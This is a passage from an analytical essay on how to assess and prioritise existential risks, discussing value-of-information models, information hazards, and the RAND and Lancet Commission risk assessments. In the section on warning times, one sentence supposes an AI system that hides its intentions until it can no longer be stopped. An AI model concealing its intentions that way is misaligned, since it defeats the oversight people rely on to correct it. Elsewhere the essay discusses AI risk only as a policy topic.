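Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, spending heavily on survival makes sense. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

In this model, a higher estimate of present risk (r) can again strengthen the case for action. The second term grows with r until r reaches 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries, and then shrinks. That threshold is 50 per cent for two centuries and 10 per cent for ten.

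It is harder to say whether the danger will be short. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would reduce the risk so much or so quickly. For example, uniting all countries would give one government a reason to protect everyone, but some countries already contain more than a twentieth of the world's people, so their stake in survival would grow less than twentyfold. Others hope that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but those make up very little of Ord's estimate of the total risk, and an engineered virus could travel with the settlers.

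Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk might then rise before falling, as some kinds of pollution have done. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments that the period of danger will be short, but objects that new technology causes most of the risk that worries pessimists, whereas consumption causes it in Aschenbrenner's model. The model's most hopeful results also assume that societies spend the right amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather leave the expense to others.

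Thorstad sets aside the argument that a powerful AI could end the period of high risk by managing every other risk. That is a large omission, because many people who think the present risk is high also expect such an AI this century.

The possibility that the danger is temporary matters even if it is unlikely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is now 20 per cent a century, with a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 0.1 per cent after two centuries and a 90 per cent chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain 16 centuries in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times the gain if the danger were certain to last, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. The value of preventing a catastrophe this century therefore depends mostly on a guess about how safe later centuries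 will be, which no assessment of present hazards can supply.

### When one action raises some risks and lowers others

The formula also assumes that a successful project only reduces risk. Scientific research is an important exception, because it makes people healthier and richer but may also help somebody engineer a deadlier virus. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) built a model to test whether speeding up science is still a good idea.

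Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But an extra year of scientific progress also brings the age of engineered pandemics forward by a year. Leaving extinction aside, those pandemics would have to kill roughly an extra 0.13 to 0.15 per cent of humanity every year to outweigh the benefits. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply far fewer extra deaths, 0.04 per cent a year for the biosecurity experts and 0.002 per cent for the superforecasters.

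Including the risk of extinction can change whether faster science does more good than harm. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a 0.023 per cent chance of extinction in each dangerous year, 143 times the superforecasters' 0.00016 per cent. If the experts are right, faster science does more harm than good if one values the long-run future at more than 100 to 500 years of present human welfare. If the superforecasters are right, that threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years.

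Clancy favours faster science. He gives the experts a 25 per cent chance of being right. He also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, in which case slowing down wouldn't help, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science would bring defences sooner. Multiplying 25, 50 and 50 per cent gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. But he acknowledges that a 6 per cent chance of a large enough loss could still outweigh the benefits. If faster science had no effect on extinction in the other 94 per cent of cases, the experts' break-even point would rise 16-fold, to between 1,600 and 8,000 years, and many people value the future more highly than that.

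Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. In an invented example, one such level carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year and humanity takes 50 years to get through it, so the total risk is 22 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the danger arrives sooner but lasts only 25 years, and the total risk is 12 per cent.

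The two models give different results because the danger ends differently in each. In Clancy's main model, something other than ordinary science, such as a transformation by AI, ends the danger at a date that doesn't depend on how fast science goes, so faster science only adds to the time in danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technological progress itself ends the danger, so faster progress ends it sooner. Clancy finds some support for the second view in how quickly researchers turned to AIDS and Covid-19. But he calculates that an extra year's progress would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2 per cent to make up for the extra year of exposure, while a year of science typically cuts ordinary mortality by only 0.26 per cent.

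Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker for dangers that come from taking a new step, such as running an experiment for the first time. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes their 2025 version, which explains that running such experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while rushing them can increase it. Suppose getting through the dangerous level above also requires ten experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. At the slower pace, the total risk is 30 per cent. If doubling the pace doubles the danger of each experiment, the total is 28 per cent, so going faster still lowers the risk slightly. If doubling the pace triples the danger of each experiment, the total is 35 per cent.

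The same trade-off arises with advanced AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the argument that an early superintelligence could protect humanity from other new technologies, but notes that hurrying leaves less time to make the AI safe. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made risks add up to about 8.7 per cent a century. If that risk is spread evenly, getting a protective AI ten years earlier avoids about 0.9 percentage points. If the AI itself carries a 10 per cent risk, hurrying reduces the overall risk only if that figure stays below 10.9 per cent after losing ten years of safety research.

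Bostrom proposes avoiding the dilemma by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this for long, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought secrecy might keep them apart for about five years. Clancy points out that a few years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

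## When is more research worth more than acting now?

An agency that can't tell which of two projects would reduce risk more can pick one today or pay for a study first. Decision theory has a standard way of comparing these options, so the agency can check for each decision whether it should assess the risks before reducing them.

### What it is worth to know first

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency can afford only one of two measures. Option A is certain to cut existential risk by 0.10 percentage points. Option B has a 30 per cent chance of cutting it by 0.30 points and otherwise does nothing. If the agency has to choose now, A is slightly better, because B's average reduction is 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 points.

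Now suppose a study could establish whether B works. The agency would choose B in the 30 per cent of cases where it does and A in the other 70 per cent. The average reduction would be

(0.3 × 0.30) + (0.7 × 0.10) = 0.16

The study is therefore worth 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 points, more than half as much as option A itself. This is the value of information, which in general is

average result of choosing after learning the truth − result of the best choice without it

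Real studies can be wrong. If this one gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not B works, a favourable result raises the chance that B works from 30 to 63 per cent. The agency would then still choose B, but the study is worth only 0.034 points. If the study is right less than about 54 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would leave B's chance of working below the one in three it needs to match A.

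A study is also worth nothing to an agency's decision if no possible finding would change that decision. If B could cut the risk by at most 0.08 points, the agency would choose A whatever the study found. If it could afford both measures, and neither interfered with the other, it would pay for both. Even a much better estimate of the total risk might not help. If the risk turned out to be twice as large, so that both measures achieved twice as much, A would still be the better choice. The new estimate might affect how much the agency spends in total, but that is a separate decision. An agency planning its research should therefore start with the choices it faces and ask which findings would change them.

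Delay can cancel the value of a study. If the danger is spread evenly over a century, each year without a measure loses 1 per cent of the benefit. Waiting for a perfect study is then better than acting now only if the study takes less than 37.5 years. After that long, 62.5 per cent of the original benefit of 0.16 remains, which is 0.10, the same as acting now. If all the danger falls within the next ten years, the wait must be under four years for the perfect study and under about two and a half for the one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

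Sometimes the agency can act while it learns. If A is a yearly expense, such as paying staff to screen DNA orders, the agency can start it now and switch to B if the study turns out well. If the study takes ten years and the danger is spread over a century, waiting without acting reduces the risk by an average of 0.144 points, while running A in the meantime reduces it by 0.154. The agency can't switch to B later if A is a single large purchase, such as an underground shelter, that would leave no money for B.

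### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

It is harder to decide what to pay for a study, because its cost is in dollars and its benefit is in percentage points of risk. Converting one into the other requires a price for preventing a global catastrophe, and published prices run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids the conversion by asking how much an agency could pay for research and still reduce risk as cheaply as it could have without it. Let *b* be the measure that looks best before the research and *a* the one that looks best afterwards. If *c* is the cost of a measure and Δ is the amount by which it cuts the risk, the agency should pay at most the average value of

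c_b × (Δ_a ÷ Δ_b) − c_a

If an agency is about to spend $10 billion to reduce a risk and researchers find an equally effective measure that costs $6 billion, the research is worth $4 billion.

Barrett applied the formula to two kinds of near-Earth object: bright ones that astronomers can track for decades, and dark, comet-like ones that astronomers may not see until they are heading straight for the Earth. Barrett then added nuclear war to the analysis.

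Barrett compared two measures. Tracking and deflecting the bright objects would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years and do nothing about the other two dangers. Storing a year's food for 7 billion people, at 70 cents a day each, would cost $1.8 trillion and help after any of the three. Barrett assumed that each measure might prevent anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent of the catastrophes it applies to, and that the annual chance of a catastrophic nuclear war might be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 the most likely value.

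| | Nuclear war left out | Nuclear war included |
|---|---|---|
| Better measure on average | Tracking, about 20 times as cost-effective | Food, about 2.5 times as cost-effective |
| Chance that this measure really is better | 99.9% | 80% |
| Value of perfect information | $400 million | $2 billion |

Barrett concludes that research on such risks can be very valuable, and that analysts learn more by studying several risks together. The second conclusion is easier to accept, because leaving nuclear war out of the analysis changes which measure comes out best. But analysts could recognise that stored food would also help after a nuclear war without $2 billion of research.

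The dollar values are much less secure, and Barrett offers them only as an illustration. They are upper limits, since no real research removes all uncertainty. The $400 million also seems to depend on very few cases. Without nuclear war, food was the better measure in only about ten of the 10,000 sets of inputs the computer drew. If all the value of the research comes from those ten, it must average $400 billion in each, so a few different draws could change the estimate a lot. The calculation also assumes unlimited budgets and risks that stay the same from year to year, and it doesn't explicitly count the cost of waiting.

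For a full programme, Barrett suggests starting with a shallow model that covers many risks and uses only rough ranges. Analysts can then calculate which uncertainties are worth reducing and add detail there. This avoids spending years on a precise estimate for one hazard before checking whether the estimate could affect a decision.

### Which work to do early

Some research and risk-reduction work is worth far more if people do it early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord imagines someone who spends ten years on one approach to making AI safe. She may later learn that a different risk was larger, a different approach was better, or other researchers would have done the work anyway. Distant threats are hard to see clearly, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness, and this is a reason to leave targeted work until the threat is closer.

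Other work gains from an early start. Changing direction, acquiring skills and making an organisation run better all do more good the sooner they happen. Money can earn a return, and new recruits can bring in others. Ord thinks one hour spent building a field early could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast might change the field's values or make it collapse. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, and extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start.

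Ord therefore recommended concentrating on priorities, skills and growth for about a decade and doing more of the research on specific risks after that. He thought it plausible that targeted research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He made an exception for early risk assessment, meaning research into whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter most, because it helps set the direction for everyone else.

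The advice assumes that there will be a later. In 2014 the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which seemed to leave plenty of time. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that only people working now can prepare for a danger that comes early. If it comes late, many more people will have worked on it, so one extra person today adds less. He compared extra safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with extra work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now:

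value of early-case work ÷ value of late-case work = P × N × R

P is how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival. N is how relevant today's work would be to the early case compared with the late one. R is how much work people will eventually do on the late case compared with the early one. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, and multiplying the median guesses gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. On these guesses, work on the early case was about three times as valuable as work on the late case, even though early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely.

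In a second model, work done today attracts more work later. The ratio in this model was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case was more valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The individual guesses varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every input and 153 with the highest.

AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. If early arrival is now as likely as late arrival and the other medians still hold, the two models give values of 15 and 3, both of which favour preparing for the early case. The decade that Ord set aside for building the field is also over. Both lines of argument support more direct work on AI safety now than they did in 2015.

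Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that planners needn't wait to find out. People working on the problem can spread their efforts over a range of possible dates. They can do the same for other risks, whose timing differs. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out that asteroid risk is spread roughly evenly over time, while climate change is likely to do moderate harm soon and perhaps much greater harm later. A very large climate disaster in the next ten years would probably come from an unforeseen feedback in the climate system, so preparing for one calls for different work from cutting emissions over the long term.

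### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The value-of-information calculation depended on an estimate that option B had a 30 per cent chance of working. Under deep uncertainty, analysts can't agree on such a number. They may be able to list plausible futures but not rank them by likelihood, or they may not even know which futures to list. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines Robust Decision Making, a method for such cases that researchers at RAND developed around the turn of the millennium. Analysts use a computer to test each policy in many possible futures, look for policies that do reasonably well in nearly all of them, and work out which conditions make each policy fail.

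In one early application, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and using both. They couldn't test every combination of assumptions, so they selected 1,611 representative ones and identified the five assumptions that mattered most. They scored each policy by its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best policy in the same future. Using both policies was better than the tax alone if it was at least moderately likely that climate damage would be serious and at least moderately likely that new technology would improve as more people used it. People who disagreed about the exact probabilities could therefore agree on the policy.

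Options A and B can illustrate the method on a small scale. Suppose the agency can also divide its money between them, and half the money buys half the effect. All figures are in percentage points:

| | Reduction if B works | Reduction if B fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All on B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Half on each | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the agency insists on a reduction of at least 0.05 points whatever happens, that rules out spending everything on B. Refusing to risk a regret above 0.10 rules out spending everything on A. Dividing the money meets both requirements, and the agency does not have to estimate how likely B is to work. If the chance is 30 per cent, dividing the money gives an average reduction of 0.095 points, slightly less than A's 0.10.

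Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the method may reintroduce probabilities. An analyst who counts the futures in which a policy succeeds is in effect treating them all as equally likely. B succeeds in one of the two futures in the table. If the analyst listed three separate ways for B to fail, B would succeed in only one of four futures, although nothing about B had changed. They think this objection may have an answer.

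They also find no long-run record of success for the method, because the policies it is meant for will play out over generations. They find no guidance either on how small a regret has to be to count as small, so somebody still has to decide how much danger is acceptable when the risk is existential.

### The least that anyone needs to know

Food reserves and disease surveillance are attractive under deep uncertainty because they help in many possible futures. Barrett notes that stored food keeps most of its value because people can eat it before it expires and replace it with new stock. If no disaster came, a reserve would therefore cost far less than the $1.8 trillion. An isolated refuge has few everyday uses, so the case for building one depends more on how likely extreme catastrophes are.

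Even a food reserve needs some assessment to show that the food would reach hungry people and that buying it wouldn't raise prices so much that poor people go hungry now. The size of the reserve also depends on how severe the disaster might be. A reserve equal to one year's harvest would cover crop losses for about 14 years after the smallest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues simulated, but for only about 13 months after the largest. A government can decide to start a reserve without estimating the probability of nuclear war, but it can't choose a sensible size without some idea of what such a war would do to harvests.

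A plan can also leave part of the decision until later, by setting out what to do now, what to watch, and what to do if the thing being watched crosses a threshold. For instance, a government might build a three-month food reserve now and agree to double it if the world's nuclear arsenals grow beyond a set size. Asteroid monitoring already has such a rule, which triggered the formal warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 when its chance of impact reached 1 per cent. To choose what to watch, planners can list the plan's "load-bearing" assumptions, those that would make it fail if they were false, and look for early signs that each is failing.

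A plan to wait for a warning before acting works only if the warning leaves enough time to respond. Eight years would probably have been too short to deflect the asteroid 2024 YR4, so waiting for a warning before building the spacecraft might fail even with perfect telescopes. Planners should compare how long a response takes with how much warning they can expect, and prepare the response in advance if the warning is too short. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped might give no useful warning.

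### When research adds to the danger

So far, the costs of research have been time and money. Research can also increase the risk that it studies. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. He distinguishes six ways in which information can do this:

- data: specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon
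- idea: a general idea that is enough for a skilled person to work out the details
- attention: a reminder that some known possibility is especially powerful
- template: a bad example that others imitate
- signalling: what people's words or actions reveal about them
- evocation: a vivid presentation that sets off a harmful state of mind

Bostrom also classifies the hazards by the harm they do, from strengthening an enemy to upsetting markets and social norms.

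An assessor can usually leave out dangerous data, but it is much harder to avoid drawing attention to society's weaknesses. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a ranking of the worst weaknesses would shorten the search. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) describe a precedent in which American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

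Signalling also harms assessment because serious researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, leaving important questions to less able people. The disease specialists who refused to let Manheim quote them similarly feared for their reputations.

Bostrom accepts that studying existential risk could do more harm than good, though he would like to believe that it usually helps. The value-of-information calculation should include this possible harm. In the example of options A and B, perfect knowledge was worth 0.06 percentage points. A 2 per cent chance that publishing it would add 3 percentage points to the risk would cancel that benefit.

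Secrecy has drawbacks too. In 2013 researchers reported a new toxin that existing antitoxins didn't seem to neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could misuse it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence had probably delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it looked.

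Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it, and Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Outsiders found mistakes in the collider reviews, but they can't find mistakes in a risk assessment that is kept secret.

Lewis and colleagues recommend thinking about hazards before the research begins, because arguing publicly over whether to publish finished results draws attention to those results. They then ask how much the information adds to what is already available, and for whom. A few highly capable adversaries would probably discover an easy result themselves, so publishing it does little extra harm and may help defenders. If the adversaries are instead numerous and less capable, the same result might give them something they could never have worked out. When the degree of danger is unclear, they advise caution, since underestimating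 it would usually be the more harmful mistake. They also look for options between full publication and secrecy, such as checking who gets access.

Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information are so large. Where partial information is the problem, releasing more may help. Another option is to put less effort into discovering certain things.

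Assessors of existential risk can often leave dangerous details out of a public report without making it much less useful. A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on biosecurity needs to know roughly how large the risk is and how far each measure would reduce it. It rarely needs to know how an attacker would make the pathogen, so the report can omit those details and a small group of vetted reviewers can check them.

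## What have large assessment programmes produced?

Two recent programmes assessed catastrophic risks on a large scale. The research organisation RAND carried out the first in 2024, on the orders of the US Congress. A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* carried out the second and reported in October 2026. Both cover nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, but only RAND includes supervolcanoes and only the Lancet Commission includes obesity.

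### What Congress ordered

While the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act was still a bill, its supporters argued in Breaking Defense that "we can't defend against threats that are not well understood." The Act, which Congress passed in 2022, puts assessment first. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must assess the risks and write a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. FEMA then has a year to test the strategy in an exercise, and the Secretary has another year to report the results to Congress.

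The assessment must include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years and a comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely. It must also estimate the likelihood and consequences of each of the most worrying threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

The strategy depends less on the assessment than this order suggests. The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. Under those conditions, a plan for feeding people would be much the same after a war or an eruption, so planners could start it without estimating how likely either is. The strategy covers relief and readiness but not prevention, and the Act gives the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate the assessments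 and reports.

### RAND's six hazards and four kinds of harm

The Department of Homeland Security gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* came out at the end of October 2024 (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*), ten months after the Act's deadline for the first report.

RAND's report (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act lists the last five, along with "emerging technologies", as examples of hazards. RAND treated the examples as the whole list and narrowed emerging technologies to AI and synthetic biology, so its report lacks the comprehensive list that Congress wanted. Willis and colleagues do say that governments must keep looking for new hazards.

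They reviewed published research and did no new modelling or surveys. Their main search covered studies from January 2013 to September 2023, ending less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In one large database, it found 88 articles on AI, 251 on climate change and only 16 on supervolcanoes. The Act requires a new report every ten years, which is often enough for volcanoes but far too seldom for AI. The next is due in December 2033.

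Willis and colleagues describe the harm from each hazard in four ways:

- mortality, to the nearest factor of ten
- ecosystem instability, meaning damage to the natural systems that people depend on
- societal instability, meaning disruption to economies and governments
- reduced human capability, an idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which includes the loss of health, relationships and control over one's surroundings

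They wanted to include disasters that kill relatively few people but bring civil society to a halt. This choice matters most for AI, because an assessor who counted only deaths would miss much of the harm they describe. Their summary describes how AI could make nuclear war and pandemics more likely, destabilise governments and economies, and leave people with less power over their own lives, but it gives no death toll for AI.

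The drawback is that RAND gave no way to weigh one kind of harm against another. Suppose an eruption would kill 100 million people and ruin harvests for five years, while an AI system would kill hardly anyone but leave most of the world without working governments for a century. The four categories can be used to describe both disasters, but not to decide which is worse. RAND left that judgement to its readers, which is fair to people with different values but doesn't help a budget office that can fund work on only one of the two risks.

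### Why RAND did not build its report on probabilities

Willis and colleagues give two reasons. One is that there is too little evidence about many of the hazards: AI is new, the last supereruptions happened long ago, and scientists know little about what could cause sudden climate change. For the newest and least understood risks, Willis and colleagues doubt that even structured interviews with experts would produce reliable figures.

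The other reason is that people mostly use such figures to compare risks. Willis and colleagues argue that ranking the six hazards by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal", because they arise in such different ways.

They instead describe how each catastrophe could unfold and ask where somebody could intervene. Their example is solar storms, which aren't among the six hazards. A community could avoid the danger by using less electricity. Engineers could shield the grid, or switch it off when a warning comes. Utilities could keep spare high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make. If all of this failed, people would need stored food until the power came back. An official can list these options without knowing how often severe storms happen, though a utility deciding how many transformers to buy would want to know.

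The argument about thin evidence is convincing for AI but not for every hazard, and Willis and colleagues do give figures where they think they can:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supereruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions this large happen, weaker on their timing and global effects | Constant |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or falling |
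| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good on temperature in the near term, weaker on later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | Human activity is raising it | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases | Rising |
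| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, with low confidence |

Over the Act's 30 years, the first two rows give probabilities of about 1 in 500 for a supereruption and 1 in 330,000 for a large asteroid or comet. This comparison seems useful, and it obscures very little.

Congress also asked for an estimate of the total risk. The Act's exception for figures that aren't feasible or credible applies only to individual threats, but Willis and colleagues don't include the total in their list of the tasks they took on under the Act. That is understandable, because if the chance of nuclear war could be anything from negligible to 80 per cent, a total that included it would be almost as vague.

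Willis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been rising and will probably keep rising. They can conclude this without adding up the individual risks, because only the risk from asteroids and comets might be falling, and it was already small. But the conclusion depends on their having judged each trend correctly. For pandemics, they think the hazard is growing but find it unclear how much the overall risk is growing, since vaccines and detection are also improving.

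### Planning where the evidence is adequate

RAND's most practical advice is based on a chart that plots each hazard by how far its effects would spread and how good the evidence is. Where the effects are regional and the evidence is good, as with small asteroids, hurricanes made worse by climate change and the local effects of an eruption, Willis and colleagues recommend planning now with existing government procedures. For natural pandemics and large asteroids, which have fairly good evidence but global effects, they recommend planning with other countries. For AI, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change, they recommend testing strategies in many scenarios, running exercises and writing plans that can adapt.

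None of the regional hazards could end humanity. If an agency started with the easiest plans and then ran out of money, it would be ready for a hurricane but not for an engineered pandemic. Willis and colleagues recommend making plans "when" assessments have adequate evidence, and readers could easily mistake this for advice that governments wait for better evidence on the other hazards.

The quality of the evidence about a hazard is also a poor guide to whether anyone can reduce the risk. Geologists know a fair amount about supervolcanoes, but Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent an eruption. Proposals for limiting the damage include tents in the stratosphere to contain the erupted material. The evidence on AI is much weaker, yet Willis and colleagues list several things that governments and companies could do, such as keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, ensuring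 operators can withdraw a system that misbehaves, and pausing development until safety protocols exist.

Other RAND researchers have since asked experts about such measures directly. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe a Delphi study in which 24 American specialists judged 11 kinds of law and policy over three rounds. The specialists were only somewhat optimistic about the feasibility of these approaches. This kind of study does not establish how large the risk is, but it is more relevant to the decisions legislators have to make.

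### What the government has done since

The Act sets a deadline for the assessment but not for the strategy. The exercise is due within a year after the strategy is finished, and the final report within a year after the exercise, so neither deadline arrives if FEMA never writes the strategy. It is unclear whether FEMA has written it. The duty to write it was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*.

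FEMA's own future has been in doubt for much of that time. President Trump called for the agency's dissolution in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes elsewhere that FEMA has also reported staff shortages and insufficient disaster funds. KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026) reports that a review council proposed in 2026 that FEMA concentrate on catastrophic incidents and leave more of the rest to state, local and tribal governments. That focus could make FEMA well suited to take on the strategy, if it keeps enough staff to write it.

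An earlier version of the U.S. bill made the President responsible for the assessment, supported by a committee that a senior representative of the President would co-chair. *Senate Report 117-254* explains that the committee would also have checked, for each risk it identified, whether the government's plans to keep operating were adequate. The final Act omits this check, which might have been the most direct use of the assessment because it would have compared each risk with an existing plan.

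### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Its two chairs are Natalia Kanem, former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the event was to introduce a new framework for "prioritizing action".

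The Commission measures harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It listed only threats that would cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100 in its reference scenario, which is its main forecast. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that 17 threats qualified. According to Kanem, Covid-19 caused about 500 million DALYs, or about half the threshold.

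Kanem called the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive". It covers the largest causes of future ill health that policy can still change, so it includes obesity, poor mental health and lack of education as well as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The Commission modelled a best and a worst plausible future and used the difference between them to estimate how much policy could change. For obesity the difference is 23 billion DALYs, or 46 times the toll of Covid-19. This method can rank problems differently from a ranking by total harm. Suppose one disease would cause 40 billion DALYs in the worst future and 35 billion in the best, and another would cause 30 billion and 7 billion. The first does more harm in both futures, but policy could prevent 23 billion DALYs from the second and only 5 billion from the first.

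That is closer to what a health minister needs than a list of the biggest killers. The gap doesn't account for cost, so it can't show where the next billion dollars would do most good. It also depends on how wide a range of futures the modellers consider plausible. If that range runs from no harm to disaster, as it well might for a new technology, the gap will be large partly because the modellers know so little.

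Kanem said that two of the threats carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction" this century: nuclear war that leads to worldwide famine, and the malicious use of AI, for example to build biological weapons. The Commission had no records from which to estimate that risk, so it borrowed figures from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at about 0.4 per cent and AI specialists put it at 3 per cent. Those forecasts covered AI in general, so they only roughly fit a category limited to malicious use. They are also four years old, and the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress.

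The Commission accepts that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction, but it left them out because they are very unlikely to do so before 2100.

### How each measure shaped the list

The table below, which is not the Commission's, gives a rough calculation of which risks would meet a threshold of a billion DALYs. It combines the tournament's forecasts with RAND's rates for eruptions and impacts, and counts each death as 40 lost years of healthy life. For nuclear war and the eruption, it assumes a death toll of a tenth of humanity, the tournament's minimum for a catastrophe.

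| Event | Chance by 2100 | Deaths | Expected loss (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe (superforecasters) | 4% | 800 million | 1.3 |
| Extinction by AI (superforecasters) | 0.38% | 8 billion | 1.2 |
| Extinction by AI (AI specialists) | 3% | 8 billion | 9.6 |
| Supereruption | 0.5% | 800 million | 0.16 |
| Impact of a 3 km asteroid | 0.0007% | 8 billion | 0.002 |

Even if the asteroid killed everybody, it would fall short of the threshold by a factor of about 400, so the Commission had good reason to leave it out. The case for leaving out supervolcanoes is weaker, because an eruption that killed about 5 billion people would reach the threshold, and nobody knows the likely toll to within a factor of six.

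Extinction by AI qualifies on either forecast, but measured in DALYs it is a smaller problem than obesity, even if the AI specialists are right, because DALYs simply add up separate losses and the count stops at 2100. A reader who gives much weight to the people who would otherwise have lived after 2100 would rank extinction first. The Commission partly allowed for this by highlighting the two threats that could cause extinction.

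The cut-off also matters for climate change. Mouzo (2026), in *Nuclear war and the malicious use of artificial intelligence*, reports the Commission's warning that climate change could threaten humanity with extinction in later centuries. A list that ends at 2100 excludes that danger, even though emissions this century would help cause it. RAND's horizon is even shorter, at 30 years.

RAND took its list from a statute and the Commission used a threshold to choose its own, and each method tends to miss certain risks. Congress could name a hazard however unlikely it was, but RAND spent little effort on hazards that Congress hadn't named. The Commission's threshold admitted problems that nobody would have thought to put in a law about catastrophes, but it excludes any problem with a small expected toll, however bad the worst case.

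Neither list would serve the other's purpose well. A health ministry that used RAND's list would overlook most of what will make its citizens ill. The Commission's list would be a poor guide for an emergency agency because it includes obesity but not a volcanic eruption that might cut off the food supply.

### Assessments tied to a decision

Neither programme obliges anyone to act on its findings. AI developers' risk reports are more closely tied to a decision, because companies use them in deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for testing new models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards to those that reach a set threshold. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges the results, although some also invite outside testers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models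 to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show that they comply by following the Act's code of practice, under which they decide in advance how much risk they will accept and report their assessment to the European Commission's AI Office. The office provides a real outside check, since it can demand further information and evaluate a model itself, but it usually starts with the company's own evidence and proposed risk limit.

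### Who should do the assessing?

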